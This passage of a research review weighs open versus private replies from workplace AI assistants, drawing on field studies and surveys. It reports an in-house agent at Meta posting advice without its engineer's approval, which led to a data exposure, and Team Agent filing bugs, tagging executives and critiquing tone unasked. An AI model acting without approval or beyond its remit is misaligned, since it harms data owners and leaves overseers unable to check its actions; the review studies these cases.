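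An assistant could use that remedy when it answers in the open. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026), which describes the research on AI in groups as "suggestive", mentions two ways to make people rely less on bad advice, which are asking a peer for a second opinion on selected cases and having an AI argue against the group's view. Chiang, Lu and colleagues tested the latter in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*. For the engineer, the second opinion looks more promising, because a devil's advocate might only raise an objection that applies to every old article, such as that it can be out of date. Tagging the deployment team for a second opinion, as the coding agent Devin tagged the owner of some broken code, would raise s as well as r, because the team would know that the question was meant for them.

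### How fast open collaboration repairs errors

Wikipedia offers the best-known field evidence that people will correct mistakes they come across. Its articles are public, almost anyone can edit them, and the site records every change, so researchers can measure how long errors last.

In *Studying Cooperation and Conflict between Authors with history flow Visualizations* (2004), Viégas, Wattenberg and Dave found that when someone deleted most of a Wikipedia article, the median time to repair was 2.8 minutes. In *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia* (2007), Priedhorsky and colleagues estimated that editors fixed 42% of damage before it had been viewed more than about once. Some damage lasted much longer and still reached a large audience because popular pages have so many readers.

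Most of this damage was obvious, such as an article that had disappeared or filled up with insults, so k is close to 1. The philosopher P. D. Magnus tested a case more like the engineer's for *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia* (2008). He added 36 plausible but false statements to articles about philosophers and removed any that remained after 48 hours. By then, editors had dealt with between a third and a half of the 36.

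That is a respectable rate for errors that only a knowledgeable reader would notice, and higher than the 26% in the first row of the table. But the corrections took up to two days, and the engineer plans to deploy again in a few minutes. Unlike a Slack channel, Wikipedia also has volunteers who patrol recent changes and get alerts about articles they follow. Editors may have removed some of Magnus's false claims because they found one and then looked up what else the same account had written.

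A correction on Wikipedia also replaces the error. In a channel, the assistant's wrong answer stays up and the correction appears somewhere below it, so someone who reads only the first reply can miss the correction. An assistant that edited its own reply after a colleague objected would work more like a wiki.

### What other readers learn from a correction

When the colleague does object, her message has to persuade the engineer and the three others who are about to deploy. Leticia Bode and Emily Vraga have studied what they call observed correction, in which people on social media see someone else being corrected.

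*See Something, Say Something* (2018) showed participants a simulated Facebook feed containing a false story about the Zika virus. Some participants then saw accurate stories that Facebook's algorithm appeared to have selected, while others saw users reply with accurate stories. Both kinds of correction reduced false beliefs about equally, including among people inclined to believe in conspiracies. The participants were onlookers, who may be easier to correct than the person who posted the false story because they have no need to defend it.

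A single correction doesn't always reduce false beliefs. In *Using Expert Sources to Correct Health Misinformation in Social Media* (2017), Vraga and Bode found that one correction from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did, but one from an ordinary user did not. Readers apparently needed a reason to trust the source of the correction.

People in the channel often have a reason to accept a colleague's correction. They may know that she worked on the migration, and she can link to its notes. A new hire might be just as right but much less persuasive, particularly against a reply that cites a company document. If so, the model's assumption that everyone accepts a correction is safest when the person making it has an established reputation.

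These experiments also placed the correction right next to the false claim and measured beliefs soon afterwards, so they provide little evidence about someone who has read the assistant's reply, closed Slack and started deploying. They suggest that an open correction can protect several people at once, including some who would never have asked. A correction in a private exchange with the engineer would not reach the other three.

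### The incident at Meta

In March 2026, an in-house AI agent at Meta posted bad advice on an internal discussion forum where colleagues could see it, and someone acted on it before anyone stopped them. A software engineer had used the agent to analyse a technical question that another employee had asked on the forum. According to The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, which draws on an internal incident report, the agent posted its answer without the engineer's approval.

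A second employee followed the advice, and the resulting chain of events exposed sensitive company and user data to unauthorised staff. The exposure lasted nearly two hours, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. Meta classed the incident as "Sev 1", its second-highest level of severity. The company confirmed the incident but said that nobody had mishandled user data and that it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

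The answer was labelled as AI-generated and posted on a forum where other engineers could read it, so in principle it had the protection that advocates of open replies want. Neither account reports how many people read the post, whether any of them recognised the problem, or how long it had been up when the second employee acted. The data was exposed for two hours, but the bad advice may have stood uncorrected for much less time, or for longer.

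The incident shows what happens when a correction comes too late. The engineer who had run the agent was best placed to prevent the accident, and expected to see its analysis before anyone else did. An approval step would have let the engineer check the advice before anyone could act on it, though the engineer would also have needed to know enough to see what was wrong with it. A private reply would not have been safer, since the same employee could have followed the same advice with even fewer people able to object. The incident can't show that open replies fail more often than they succeed, because a correction that prevents an accident rarely makes the news.

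## What do teams lose when questions go to a private assistant?

Colleagues who see a question can do more than correct a wrong answer. They may notice a gap in the documentation, learn what a new hire is struggling with, or mention a problem the asker didn't know about. A team can lose these benefits because the exchange is private, or because the question went to a machine, so no other person thought about it.

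Teams usually lose a colleague's involvement and the visibility of the exchange together, but not always. A Shopify employee who asks River something in a public channel hasn't consulted a colleague, although colleagues can read the exchange and join in. If the engineer had sent the colleague a direct message about the 500 error, a person would have answered, but the other 38 people in the channel would have learned nothing. Plenty of help at work was already private before AI. When someone asks an assistant in private instead of messaging a colleague, the team loses the colleague's involvement but no visibility, because the message to the colleague would also have been private.

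| Where the question goes | Can the team see it? | Does another person think about it? |
|---|---|---|
| To colleagues, in a channel | Yes | Yes, if anyone responds |
| To one colleague, by direct message | No | Yes |
| To an assistant that replies openly | Yes | Only if someone joins in |
| To an assistant, by direct message | No | No |
| To colleagues in a channel, where an assistant replies privately | The question but not the answer | Only if someone responds anyway |

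### A month with CHOIR in four laboratories

The most detailed field evidence on questions hidden from colleagues comes from CHOIR, a Slack assistant for university labs that lets students share its answers anonymously. Its developers ran it in four labs for a month in summer 2025, when new students were joining remotely and had many questions. CHOIR answers from a lab's own documents, such as its handbook. If these don't cover a question, it is instructed to say so and show any related passages. Only the lab's director can approve changes to the documents.

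Directors and students asked CHOIR 107 questions, and it could answer 45 of them (42%) from the documents. The other 62 questions showed what the documents lacked, which would have been very useful to a director who could see them.

In one lab, students asked all 14 of their questions in public channels. They said they knew each other well and wanted others to benefit from the answers. Students in the other three labs asked most of their questions by direct message because they worried about looking foolish or bothering people.

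Students could share a private exchange afterwards, but they shared only 11 of their 95 questions, six of those anonymously. As a result, two lab directors wondered in their final interviews whether anyone had used CHOIR, and were surprised to see the figures. One pointed out that she couldn't clear up students' confusion if she didn't know what confused them.

Some questions got a person's help even though the rest of the lab didn't see them. One student found it simpler to message the director than to use CHOIR "as, like a middleman", and another would have gone straight to a particular senior student.

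When the director of the open lab saw a question CHOIR couldn't answer, he or she wrote the missing text and then asked CHOIR the same question in the channel. This tested the new text and let the student know there was now an answer.

### The open lab and the private labs

*CHOIR* gives the number of times each director updated the documents and the number of words they added.

| Lab | How students mostly asked | Documentation before the study | Updates | Words added |
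|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In public channels | None | 19 | 1,153 |
| 2 | By direct message | Yes | 5 | 262 |
| 3 | By direct message | None | 1 | 109 |
| 4 | By direct message | Yes | 13 | 470 |

Labs 1 and 3 are the fairest to compare because neither had organised documentation, and the researchers helped both assemble a starter set from sources such as lab websites and department handbooks. Lab 1's director then added more than ten times as many words as Lab 3's. Lab 1's students asked only 14 questions. Together, the other three labs had 81 student questions and added 841 words to their documents.

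This suggests that visible questions lead to better documents, and the account from Lab 1's director explains how. But the four labs had different cultures, and the researchers didn't assign them to ask openly or privately. Lab 1's students asked in public because they got on well, and a friendly, cooperative lab may also have a director who enjoys writing a handbook. One of its students mostly used CHOIR to help the director find missing material, so in that case the wish to improve the documents led to the open questions.

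The directors also differed. Lab 1 does research on software engineering, and its director edited the documents directly on GitHub, a site for storing and editing code, because he knew it well. Lab 3 works on physical ergonomics, and its director may have found editing them there harder. She told the researchers that she had received no requests to answer questions.

Lab 4 also fits the pattern poorly, because its students mostly asked in private, yet its director made 13 updates. He co-wrote the paper and had been curating his lab's documents by hand before the study, so he had more reason than most to keep them current. The paper's first two authors also belong to his lab, but they didn't use CHOIR during the study. His updates suggest that a sufficiently motivated director can keep documents current without open questions, but few managers have a research interest in their own documentation.

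The paper also has two small inconsistencies, neither of which affects the comparison between labs. Its abstract gives 21 participants, but it lists four directors and 18 students, which makes 22. In one place it says that students left 86 questions unshared, but if they shared 11 of 95, the number is 84.

### A missing answer and a wrong one

CHOIR's developers measured gaps in documents, which are easier to find than errors. When CHOIR has no answer, it reports that it has none, so a director could use a simple list of failed questions to see what to write. The engineer's assistant found an article and gave a confident but mistaken answer. That exchange would never appear on such a list, so a director would have to read the answer to find the mistake.

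*CHOIR* describes only one wrong answer in detail. A student in Lab 3 asked privately which courses to take, and CHOIR named two required courses but got a course code wrong. She knew the right code and submitted a correction. So an asker can correct an error alone, but this student, unlike the engineer, already knew enough to recognise it.

Other students hesitated to correct the documents even when they had something to add. One worried that a mistake of hers would stay there and mislead every student after her. Making corrections more visible and permanent can make a mistake more serious for the person offering the correction, as well as for the person asking. A reply in a thread may feel less risky than an edit to the handbook because it doesn't look like official policy.

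### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

The same shift from public to private has happened on a far larger scale on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions and anyone can read an answer, vote on it or point out what's wrong with it. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many programmers began asking it instead.

Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs measured ChatGPT's early effect on Stack Overflow in *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023). They compared the site with its Russian and Chinese counterparts, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less capable at the time. A general decline in online questions should also have affected these sites. Weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell by 16% relative to them. According to *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow*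 (2026), the later published version reported a 25% fall in activity within six months of ChatGPT's release.

The public record also grew more slowly. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) found that questions with an accepted answer, one the asker had marked as solving the problem, fell from 212,775 in the period before the release to 157,187 in the period after it.

Those early figures date from when chatbots were much weaker. On Ethereum Stack Exchange, a smaller sister site for people who build software on the Ethereum blockchain, questions fell about 90%, from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025. The median wait for a first answer rose almost fourfold, from 3.35 hours to 12.83.

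But *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) also shows that AI is not solely to blame. Highly rated users wrote 53.5% of the site's accepted answers in 2020 and only 10.9% in 2022, so most of the experts had stopped answering before ChatGPT could have had much effect. A company could likewise wrongly blame a new assistant for a quiet channel when the channel's best contributors had left the year before.

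### Which questions disappear first

The questions people stopped asking on Stack Overflow were mostly easy ones. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to sort a sample of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years after its release, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%. The total was shrinking, so the number of advanced questions may not have risen.

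Teams can lose something even when easy questions disappear, because a question that looks easy may have an answer that has changed. "Is this error transient?" is a basic technical question, but answering it correctly depended on last month's migration. Many easy questions repeat earlier ones, and people who answer them for the fifth time may be glad to stop. But these questions also let experienced people discover, with little effort, that the standard answer is out of date.

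Han and colleagues also found that the decline in easy questions came almost entirely from topics with a large archive of earlier questions, which AI models could learn from. This suggests that public chatbots should not reduce questions about one company's deployment system, because they have never seen the company's documents. But once a workplace assistant can search the handbook and years of Slack messages, easy questions about the company may decline as easy questions about Python did.

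The assistant may then have too few good sources. AI developers trained their models on Stack Overflow's public answers, and a workplace assistant such as Glean's similarly draws on past Slack messages by searching them. If the engineer's colleague had explained the migration in the thread, the assistant could have found her explanation the next time someone asked. After a private reply, the old article is still the best source available.

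According to *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow*, earlier research found that newer users with weak ties to the community accounted for most of Stack Overflow's decline, while experienced contributors stayed active. Han and colleagues cite evidence that Reddit, which people use more for conversation, saw no comparable decline. Perhaps people keep asking one another questions where they have relationships. That is encouraging for a close team, like CHOIR's open lab, but less so for a new remote hire who doesn't know anyone yet.

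Evidence from Stack Overflow can't separate the harm of asking privately from the harm of no longer consulting people, because a programmer who turns to ChatGPT does both. The site's users were also mostly strangers rather than colleagues, and none of these studies counted the wrong answers that someone would otherwise have corrected.

### Fewer questions for colleagues

Most of the evidence from inside companies comes from asking people how their habits have changed. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Employees said they now turned to Claude first with questions they once asked colleagues. One said they asked "way more questions" than before and took 80–90% of them to Claude.

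The drop in questions to colleagues is smaller than that figure suggests, because the total number of questions had grown. If the employee used to ask colleagues every question and now asks three times as many overall, colleagues would still get 30–60% as many as before. Many of the questions Claude received may be ones the employee would otherwise not have asked.

About half of those interviewed reported no change in how their team worked together. Others missed the contact with colleagues. One disliked hearing "have you asked Claude?" as the usual response to a question, which suggests that colleagues can themselves send people to the assistant. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff came with questions less often, but thought they got better answers and learned faster.

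The junior staff may well have learned faster and still missed problems in Claude's answers. A security engineer described a proposal from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", like one from a talented junior engineer, and only someone with experience would have seen the problem. If junior staff take their questions to Claude in private, the senior people who could spot such problems see fewer of these proposals.

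The interviews help show what people notice, but they are a poor basis for estimating how common it is. The interviewees worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude. They knew their answers weren't anonymous, and they were the first 53 people to respond. The models have also improved a lot since August 2025, so Anthropic's staff may now ask colleagues even less.

### The 74% figure

Several news outlets reported in 2026 that about three-quarters of regular AI users now ask a chatbot things they would once have asked a colleague. FM magazine's *Employees increasingly consult AI, not coworkers* and TechRadar's *Report warns employees are increasingly asking AI questions* both took the figure from a survey of more than 22,000 people that MyIQ, which sells cognitive tests and training, ran in June and July. The two articles therefore count as one piece of evidence.

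The 74% covers only regular AI users, and it includes anyone who has redirected some questions, from one a month to nearly all of them. In the same survey, 59% said they asked colleagues for second opinions less often. This is closer to error correction, since a second opinion is a request to check something. The survey also found that 46% said they knew less about how their colleagues think. Leonardi found the reverse among staff who could read one another's messages. MyIQ cautioned that its findings "do not establish that AI use directly weakens workplace relationships".

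Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) surveyed 1,106 employed American adults, including those who don't use AI, and 20% said AI now handled at least one task they had previously given to a coworker or contractor. This doesn't conflict with the earlier survey, because handing over a task is a bigger step than asking a question. But the 20% figure is a better indication of how many workers have made a substantial change.

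MindLounge's *Who do we ask when we can ask AI?* (2026) describes an October 2026 survey by Clutch, a marketplace for business services, of 669 Americans who regularly use AI at work. When they had a question, 45% went to AI first, 16% to a coworker and 9% to a manager. Although 57% said AI had created silos on their teams, 90% said they collaborated with coworkers at least as much as before. People may be asking fewer small questions while collaborating as much as ever on shared projects, or respondents may have agreed with whatever statement was in front of them.

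In Microsoft's 2025 survey of 31,000 workers, as Newser reported, 42% of those asked why they used AI instead of a colleague cited its constant availability, 30% cited its speed and quality, and only 17% cited not being judged. An assistant that answers in a public channel is just as available and fast as a private one, so for many questions a company could keep what people like about AI while letting colleagues see the answers.

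Privacy matters for some questions, though. In the Clutch survey, 76% of respondents had at least once asked AI something they were too embarrassed to ask a person.

### What only a person adds

Some of what a team loses would be lost even if every exchange with the assistant were public. Before building CHOIR, its developers interviewed 11 professors, and one objected to the whole idea. If a student asked how many hours a week they should work, the professor would want to find out why they were asking, which mattered more than the number. The student may be exhausted or may have fallen out with a labmate, and a chatbot that answers by quoting the handbook would miss that.

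Other professors wanted to keep answering some questions in person, even repetitive ones, because students take advice more seriously from a professor. Some also liked passing questions to senior students to give them practice as mentors.

An open reply preserves part of this, because the professor would at least see the question and could follow it up. But once the assistant has given an adequate answer, the professor has less opportunity to step in, and the senior student has nothing left to explain. A company that cares about mentoring might want its assistant to wait before answering some questions, or to suggest a person to talk to alongside the answer.

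A private assistant can involve people too. Answer Garden, a system from 1990, routed questions it couldn't answer to experts, who could then add their answers to the system. An expert therefore saw the question even though the asker had not put it to a group. Later field studies found that people were reluctant to burden the experts, and that experts and askers disagreed about how detailed an answer should be. Routing also works only if the system detects that it has no good answer, so it would not have helped the engineer.

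### Telling the two losses apart

One experiment compared the effect of using AI at all with the effect of using it in private. Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, asked 248 American knowledge workers to imagine preparing for a presentation due that day. Each read ten short scenarios. For nearly all participants, two scenarios involved doing a task without AI, and the other eight involved using an AI assistant, either privately or in a workspace where colleagues could see the exchange. After each scenario, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they would value, seek and use feedback from a named colleague. The average of these ratings was the measure of help-seeking.

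Scores were 0.24 points lower in scenarios with AI than in those without it. Among the AI scenarios, scores were 0.31 points lower when AI use was private than when colleagues could see it.

The private and shared scenarios were about equally common, so the effect of privacy can be roughly separated from the effect of using AI. Help-seeking must have been about 0.15 points above the AI average when the AI was shared and about 0.15 points below it when the AI was private. Compared with working without AI, help-seeking therefore fell by about 0.09 points with shared AI and 0.39 points with private AI. More than three-quarters of the drop with private AI was associated with privacy rather than with AI use itself.

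Participants' comments suggest why. Asking for help after using AI in private felt like more of an imposition. If colleagues could already see the exchange, the participant wouldn't have to explain the problem from the beginning, and colleagues would know that the participant had used AI and had tried to solve the problem first.

This seems to contradict Almog's finding that people relied less on AI advice when an evaluator could see them doing so. But Chow and colleagues told participants that they had already used the AI and asked what they would do next. Visibility could make people hesitate to use an assistant but make it easier for those who do to bring in a colleague.

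AI reduced help-seeking most for brainstorming, by 0.41 points, and by 0.26 for getting feedback on a piece of work. For looking up information, the kind of question the engineer asked, the drop was 0.12 and could have been due to chance. With or without AI, people were less inclined to involve a colleague when looking up information. An assistant that answers factual questions may therefore displace less conversation than the surveys imply.

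These results describe what people said they would do in an imagined office. The participants used AI at work at least a few times a week, and the researchers excluded people who distrusted it. Nobody had to interrupt a real colleague or received a wrong answer. The effects are also modest, at less than half a point on a five-point scale. The ranking of private below shared use is more convincing than the exact sizes of the effects.

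### From a private reply to a private question

The engineer's case differs from most of this evidence because the engineer asked people, not an assistant. Everyone in the channel could see the question, unlike the ones CHOIR's students sent by direct message. A manager who reads the channel would know that someone was confused about deployment errors, and could improve the documentation without seeing the assistant's reply.

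But an engineer who posts three questions in the channel and gets a private answer to each within seconds may send the fourth straight to the assistant. The channel would then lose the question as well as the answer, and the team would be in the same position as CHOIR's private labs. Chow and colleagues found that participants who had used AI in private were less inclined to involve a colleague afterwards, which makes this plausible, but they didn't follow anyone over time.

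To test how private replies affect the number of questions people post, a company could turn them on in a random half of its channels, use open replies in the rest, and count the questions in each over several months. Researchers have made comparable measurements of other workplace changes. According to MindLounge, Microsoft's analysis of messages, calls and calendars from 61,182 employees in early 2020 found that people spent about a quarter less of their collaboration time with other groups once everyone worked from home. MindLounge looked for a similar before-and-after count of emails and conversations inside a company that had adopted AI, but found none. The closest study it found was of open-source programmers, who shifted towards working alone after getting access to an AI coding assistant.

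## Are unprompted messages worth the interruption?

Reading an assistant's answer interrupts colleagues' other work. A private reply interrupts one person, while an open reply can interrupt everyone in a channel, including people who have no use for the answer.

### Team Agent

In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) describe how staff reacted to both kinds of message. They studied Team Agent, an assistant that Google staff built and placed in more than 20 teams at one large technology company. It had its own account in each team's chats, documents and code. People could tag it, but it also filed bugs, scheduled meetings, created documents and commented on people's tone without being asked.

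Over five months, Team Agent produced more than 11,000 responses, or roughly five per team each working day if every team had it throughout. The total includes replies people asked for, which the paper doesn't separate from unsolicited ones.

The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams in June and July 2026. Eleven were software engineers, and they had used Team Agent for between a week and five months. One called it a "lifesaver", while others had learned to ignore it.

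### Its private messages

Each team could keep a list of members who had agreed to receive direct messages, and Team Agent could start private conversations only with them. One participant still complained about its messages and didn't remember anyone on the team agreeing to them. A team administrator set up the list, so members may not have known what the administrator had agreed to on their behalf.

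Messages about tone caused the most alarm. Team Agent mistook a sarcastic joke for a serious comment and privately objected to the joke's language and mood. The participant who described this said it "freaked" them out. Another participant felt a need to be "super positive all the time" to avoid complaints. But an engineering lead was impressed by a private message from Team Agent. The lead had told it in a team-wide channel to stop talking, and it asked to receive such feedback privately. The lead showed the group a screenshot of the message.

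One participant was glad when Team Agent told them privately that their work had drifted from the team's plan. A message in the channel could have embarrassed them. But nobody else could check whether the correction was right, and other participants said that Team Agent routinely cited outdated notes as if they were settled. If the plan had changed, the participant would have been in the same position as the engineer with the 500 error.

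Other research also suggests that people accept private messages from an assistant, but it is less clear that the messages help. *Can You Say This for Me?* (2026) cites earlier work in which private prompts to individuals were more effective and better received than public ones. In *Observe, Ask, Intervene* (2025), an AI co-host gave private feedback during meetings. Participants found this acceptable, but it did not improve their behaviour. This was a weak test because most of them never received any feedback. Both papers concern how people take part in a discussion, not whether they get correct answers.

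### Its open messages

The main complaint about Team Agent's public messages was noise. One participant said it spammed threads so much that the team chat lost its focus. It interrupted lively debates to suggest that people meet to settle their differences, and they then had to turn down a meeting neither side had wanted. It tagged a vice president in 16 engineering bugs. One morning, developers found a host of comments about supposed contradictions between documents, but many of those documents were just different versions of the same work.

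Some messages posted openly saved people's attention. In a 1,500-person channel, Team Agent asked two people who were dominating the conversation to move to a thread. A participant on another team appreciated its suggestion to turn a long exchange into a meeting.

One participant reported a more serious problem than noise, which arose when Team Agent reacted to a request for help in a group thread. The participant said that "people don't actually say anything now because they assume someone is handling it", although the agent wasn't helping at all. In the correction model, this would lower s, the chance that someone who could help speaks up.

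Glean's hourglass and eyes markers could mislead colleagues in the same way, although its unsolicited private replies don't leave any.

One participant moved discussions about hiring to a chat without the agent, and another thought their team might be using its chat less. An intrusive assistant that replies openly could therefore drive questions out of the channel, which is what open replies are meant to prevent.

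Interviews can show that a problem occurs and how it comes about, but Qadri and colleagues relied on what people remembered, so they can't show how often it occurs or whether Team Agent saved more time than it took up. They deliberately recruited both enthusiasts and critics, and asked each for an example of the agent helping and one of it doing harm. Seventeen people could supply vivid examples of both even if most of the 11,000 responses were unremarkable.

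The study also didn't compare teams that got private messages with teams that got open ones. Everyone worked at one company that was keen on AI, and Team Agent's developers co-wrote the paper, although other researchers ran the interviews. Researchers could use chat logs to test the report about colleagues falling silent, by comparing how often people reply to requests for help with and without a reaction from the agent.

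### A rule for when to speak

Whether a message is worth sending depends on how likely it is to help, how much it helps and how much harm it does if it doesn't. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), turned this into a decision rule for LookOut, a program that read the email a user had open and offered to schedule a meeting.

LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could act or do nothing, and either choice could be welcome or unwelcome, so there were four possible outcomes, each with its own value to the user. The program should act when acting has the higher expected value, which happens when the probability is above a threshold. That threshold rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted interruption is then more disruptive.

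Horvitz also included a third choice, asking the user first. Asking is usually less disruptive than an unwanted action but less helpful than a wanted one, so it is the best choice when the probability that the user wants the action is in the middle range. Glean's prompt that an answer is available and Claude Tag's private cards both work this way.

An engineer who posts a question clearly wants an answer, so the main uncertainty is whether the assistant's answer is right. Using that probability instead, and adding a cost for each person who reads the message, gives a rule for a channel. The assistant should speak when

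p × B > (1 − p) × H + C × n

Here p is the chance that the answer is right, B is the benefit of a right answer, H is the harm of a wrong one, C is the burden on each interrupted reader, and n is the number of readers.

Suppose an assistant's answer is 90% likely to be right. A right answer saves the asker 10 minutes, a wrong one wastes 30, and each reader loses half a minute to the interruption. Before counting interruptions, the expected benefit is 9 minutes and the expected harm is 3.

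| Readers | Expected benefit (minutes) | Expected harm plus interruptions (minutes) | Speak? | Chance of being right needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (private reply) | 9 | 3.5 | Yes | 76% |
| 10 | 9 | 8 | Yes, barely | 88% |
| 20 | 9 | 13 | No | 100% |

An unprompted answer breaks even at 12 readers. With 20 readers, it would break even only if it were certain to be right, because it would save the asker 10 minutes and take up 10 minutes of the readers' time in total.

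Far fewer people may read the reply than belong to the channel. If a quarter of a 40-person channel reads it, it is only just worth the interruption. Some of those ten may also have opened the thread out of curiosity, so they chose to spend the half minute and the assistant didn't interrupt them.

### What the rule leaves out

This rule favours private replies because it counts each extra reader only as another interruption. It omits the chance that a reader will correct the answer or need it.

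Correction by colleagues saves little time on average. If the ten readers have a 26% chance of correcting a wrong answer in time, the expected harm falls from 3 minutes to 2.2. Even certain correction would save only 3 minutes, the same amount of time lost by interrupting six people. When answers are usually right and mistakes are fairly minor, the chance of a correction doesn't justify showing every answer to a large channel.

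It matters more whether someone else needs the answer. If one of the 20 readers has the same problem as the asker, the expected benefit doubles to 18 minutes. The expected harm also doubles, to 6 minutes, because the answer could mislead both of them. With 10 minutes of interruptions, the total loss is 16 minutes, which is less than the benefit, so an open reply that failed the test now passes. This assumes that the second person would not have found the answer otherwise.

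Correction by colleagues matters more when mistakes waste more time. If a wrong answer about a deployment wastes 100 minutes instead of 30, a private reply isn't worth sending, because its expected benefit is 9 minutes and its expected loss is 10.5. Suppose the assistant instead posts the answer where ten people read it and would correct three-quarters of mistakes in time. The expected harm from mistakes falls to 2.5 minutes and the interruptions take 5, so the open reply is worth posting. If the chance of correction were only 26%, it wouldn't be, and the assistant should say nothing. The assistant should therefore give a risky answer, if at all, in a small channel of people who know the subject.

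The rule also leaves out what Team Agent's users noticed about help from colleagues. If an open reply stops a knowledgeable colleague from answering, the loss of her better answer counts against that reply. A private reply is less likely to stop her, because she can't see it.

### Experiments on unprompted help

The clearest evidence that unprompted messages can help a group comes from *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (Schumann, Bader and colleagues, 2026). Groups of four or five baseball fans discussed 34 Major League games in a chat and predicted either the winner or the total number of runs. For each question, the researchers randomly gave half the groups an agent called Scout, which followed the discussion, searched the web when it detected that the group lacked a fact, and posted what it found.

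Scout reduced the groups' error in predicting winners by 25% and raised the share of correct picks from 60.0% to 76.4%. It made no reliable difference to their predictions of total runs. The benefit narrowly missed statistical significance when the researchers analysed both kinds of prediction together, so the evidence for it is less secure than these figures make it look. Three of the four authors work for Unanimous AI, whose chat platform hosted the experiment.

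Scout sent 18% of the messages in its groups, or nearly three in each discussion of four and a half minutes. People wrote as much with Scout as without it. But everyone was already talking about the game, so Scout's messages didn't pull anyone away from other work. The groups could also ask Scout questions, and the comparison groups had no assistant, so the experiment can't show that speaking unasked is better than waiting to be asked.

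An interruption can do more harm to programmers in the middle of a task. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) recorded 398 unprompted offers of help from a coding assistant. People engaged with 53.3% of them, found 12.1% disruptive, and ignored or didn't notice 34.7%. Engagement could mean just replying to the assistant, so it doesn't show that the help was useful.

Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, studied 15 professional developers over five days of normal work. An assistant in their code editor made 229 unprompted suggestions for improving code. Developers engaged with 52% of the suggestions that came after they committed their changes, which usually marks the end of a piece of work. They dismissed 62% of those that followed an AI edit they had just rejected. The suggestions at these two points differed in content as well as timing, so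 timing may not explain the whole gap.

The developers took an average of 45 seconds to interpret an unprompted suggestion, compared with 101 seconds for help they had asked for. If everyone in a channel spent 45 seconds on a message instead of 30, the open reply in the example would break even at eight readers rather than 12. Most people would probably skim an answer to someone else's question faster than that, but the 45 seconds doesn't include the time it takes to get back to the original task.

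### Choosing the moment

These results fit older research on interruptions. According to *Counting the Wait* (2026), interruptions reliably disrupt people less at natural breaks in a task than in the middle of one. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) cites a two-week study of 18 users, who accepted identical suggestions three times as often when the moment felt right.

Software isn't good at recognising when to offer help. *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026) describes a writing assistant that relied mainly on a 20-second pause as its cue, although a writer who stops typing may be stuck or just thinking. People felt they could express themselves better with the assistant, but most other measures showed no significant difference, and users complained about its timing.

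Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Chime In?*, tested timing separately from content. They had 89 people hold 35 typed group conversations, then write 384 factual messages that could have helped. Group members marked the best point for each message and the range of points where they would have accepted it. Fifteen AI models then read the conversations one turn at a time and decided when to post each message.

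The models often posted too early. Of their choices, 46.4% came before anyone in the group would have wanted the message, and 1.0% came too late. They chose a point that someone in the group considered ideal for only 19.0% of messages. That share rose to only 22.4% when they could see five turns ahead, but to 57.8% when they could see the whole conversation. People from outside the group who also had to decide live did slightly better than the models, at 23.7%.

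The models' written reasoning helps explain this. In 92.8% of cases, they justified posting a message by its relevance. They considered waiting for a better moment in only 0.14%.

An open message is also harder to time than a private one because it has to suit more people. The range of acceptable times was typically six turns wide for one person but only three for everyone together, and for nearly a quarter of messages no time was acceptable to everyone.

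Timing is less of a problem for a question posted in a channel. Wang and colleagues found that people tended to agree on timing when a message answered a direct question, and the engineer had just asked one. The engineer wants the answer immediately, but the other 39 people in the channel may be busy with something else.

### Jarvis

An assistant can also signal that it has something to say, then wait to be invited. *Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant that joins a Zoom call and follows the discussion alongside a document the group has shared. When people miss or misstate a fact in the document, the assistant waits briefly to see whether they correct themselves. If they don't, it can speak at the next pause, or raise its hand and wait for someone to say "go ahead".

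In simulated discussions, Jarvis stayed silent 97% of the time when the speakers had fixed the problem themselves. When the researchers removed its waiting period and its check for such fixes, 80% of the time it cut in before the speakers had corrected themselves.

They then tried Jarvis with 23 participants in live discussions of research papers, where each session's leader made some errors on purpose. Of the 164 interventions Jarvis prepared, 148 were correct, 15 were partly correct and one was wrong, though Jarvis never spoke it. These results are better than the 90% in the example, but Jarvis only had to be faithful to a document that counted as correct by definition, unlike the engineer's old troubleshooting article.

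The sessions produced 223 errors and unanswered questions. Jarvis acted on 155, participants dealt with 19 before Jarvis did, and 49 went unresolved. The low number handled by participants looks discouraging for correction by colleagues, especially as participants knew that some errors would be deliberate. But Jarvis usually acted within two turns, which left people little time to speak, and they may have relied on it to do the checking.

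Ten participants preferred the raised hand, five preferred Jarvis to speak directly and eight said it depended. Participants also rated the raised hand as less intrusive, but they always tried it second, after they had become used to Jarvis. One participant found it "a little embarrassing" to be corrected repeatedly, and a raised hand lets the group decide whether a correction is worth the embarrassment.

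Waiting for permission delayed Jarvis's interventions and sometimes prevented them. The median wait was 6.5 seconds, but one lasted more than two minutes, and nine interventions expired because nobody called on Jarvis within a minute. In ten cases, someone stated the right fact before Jarvis could deliver it. Jarvis's effort was wasted in those cases, but the result was good for the group because it had corrected itself.

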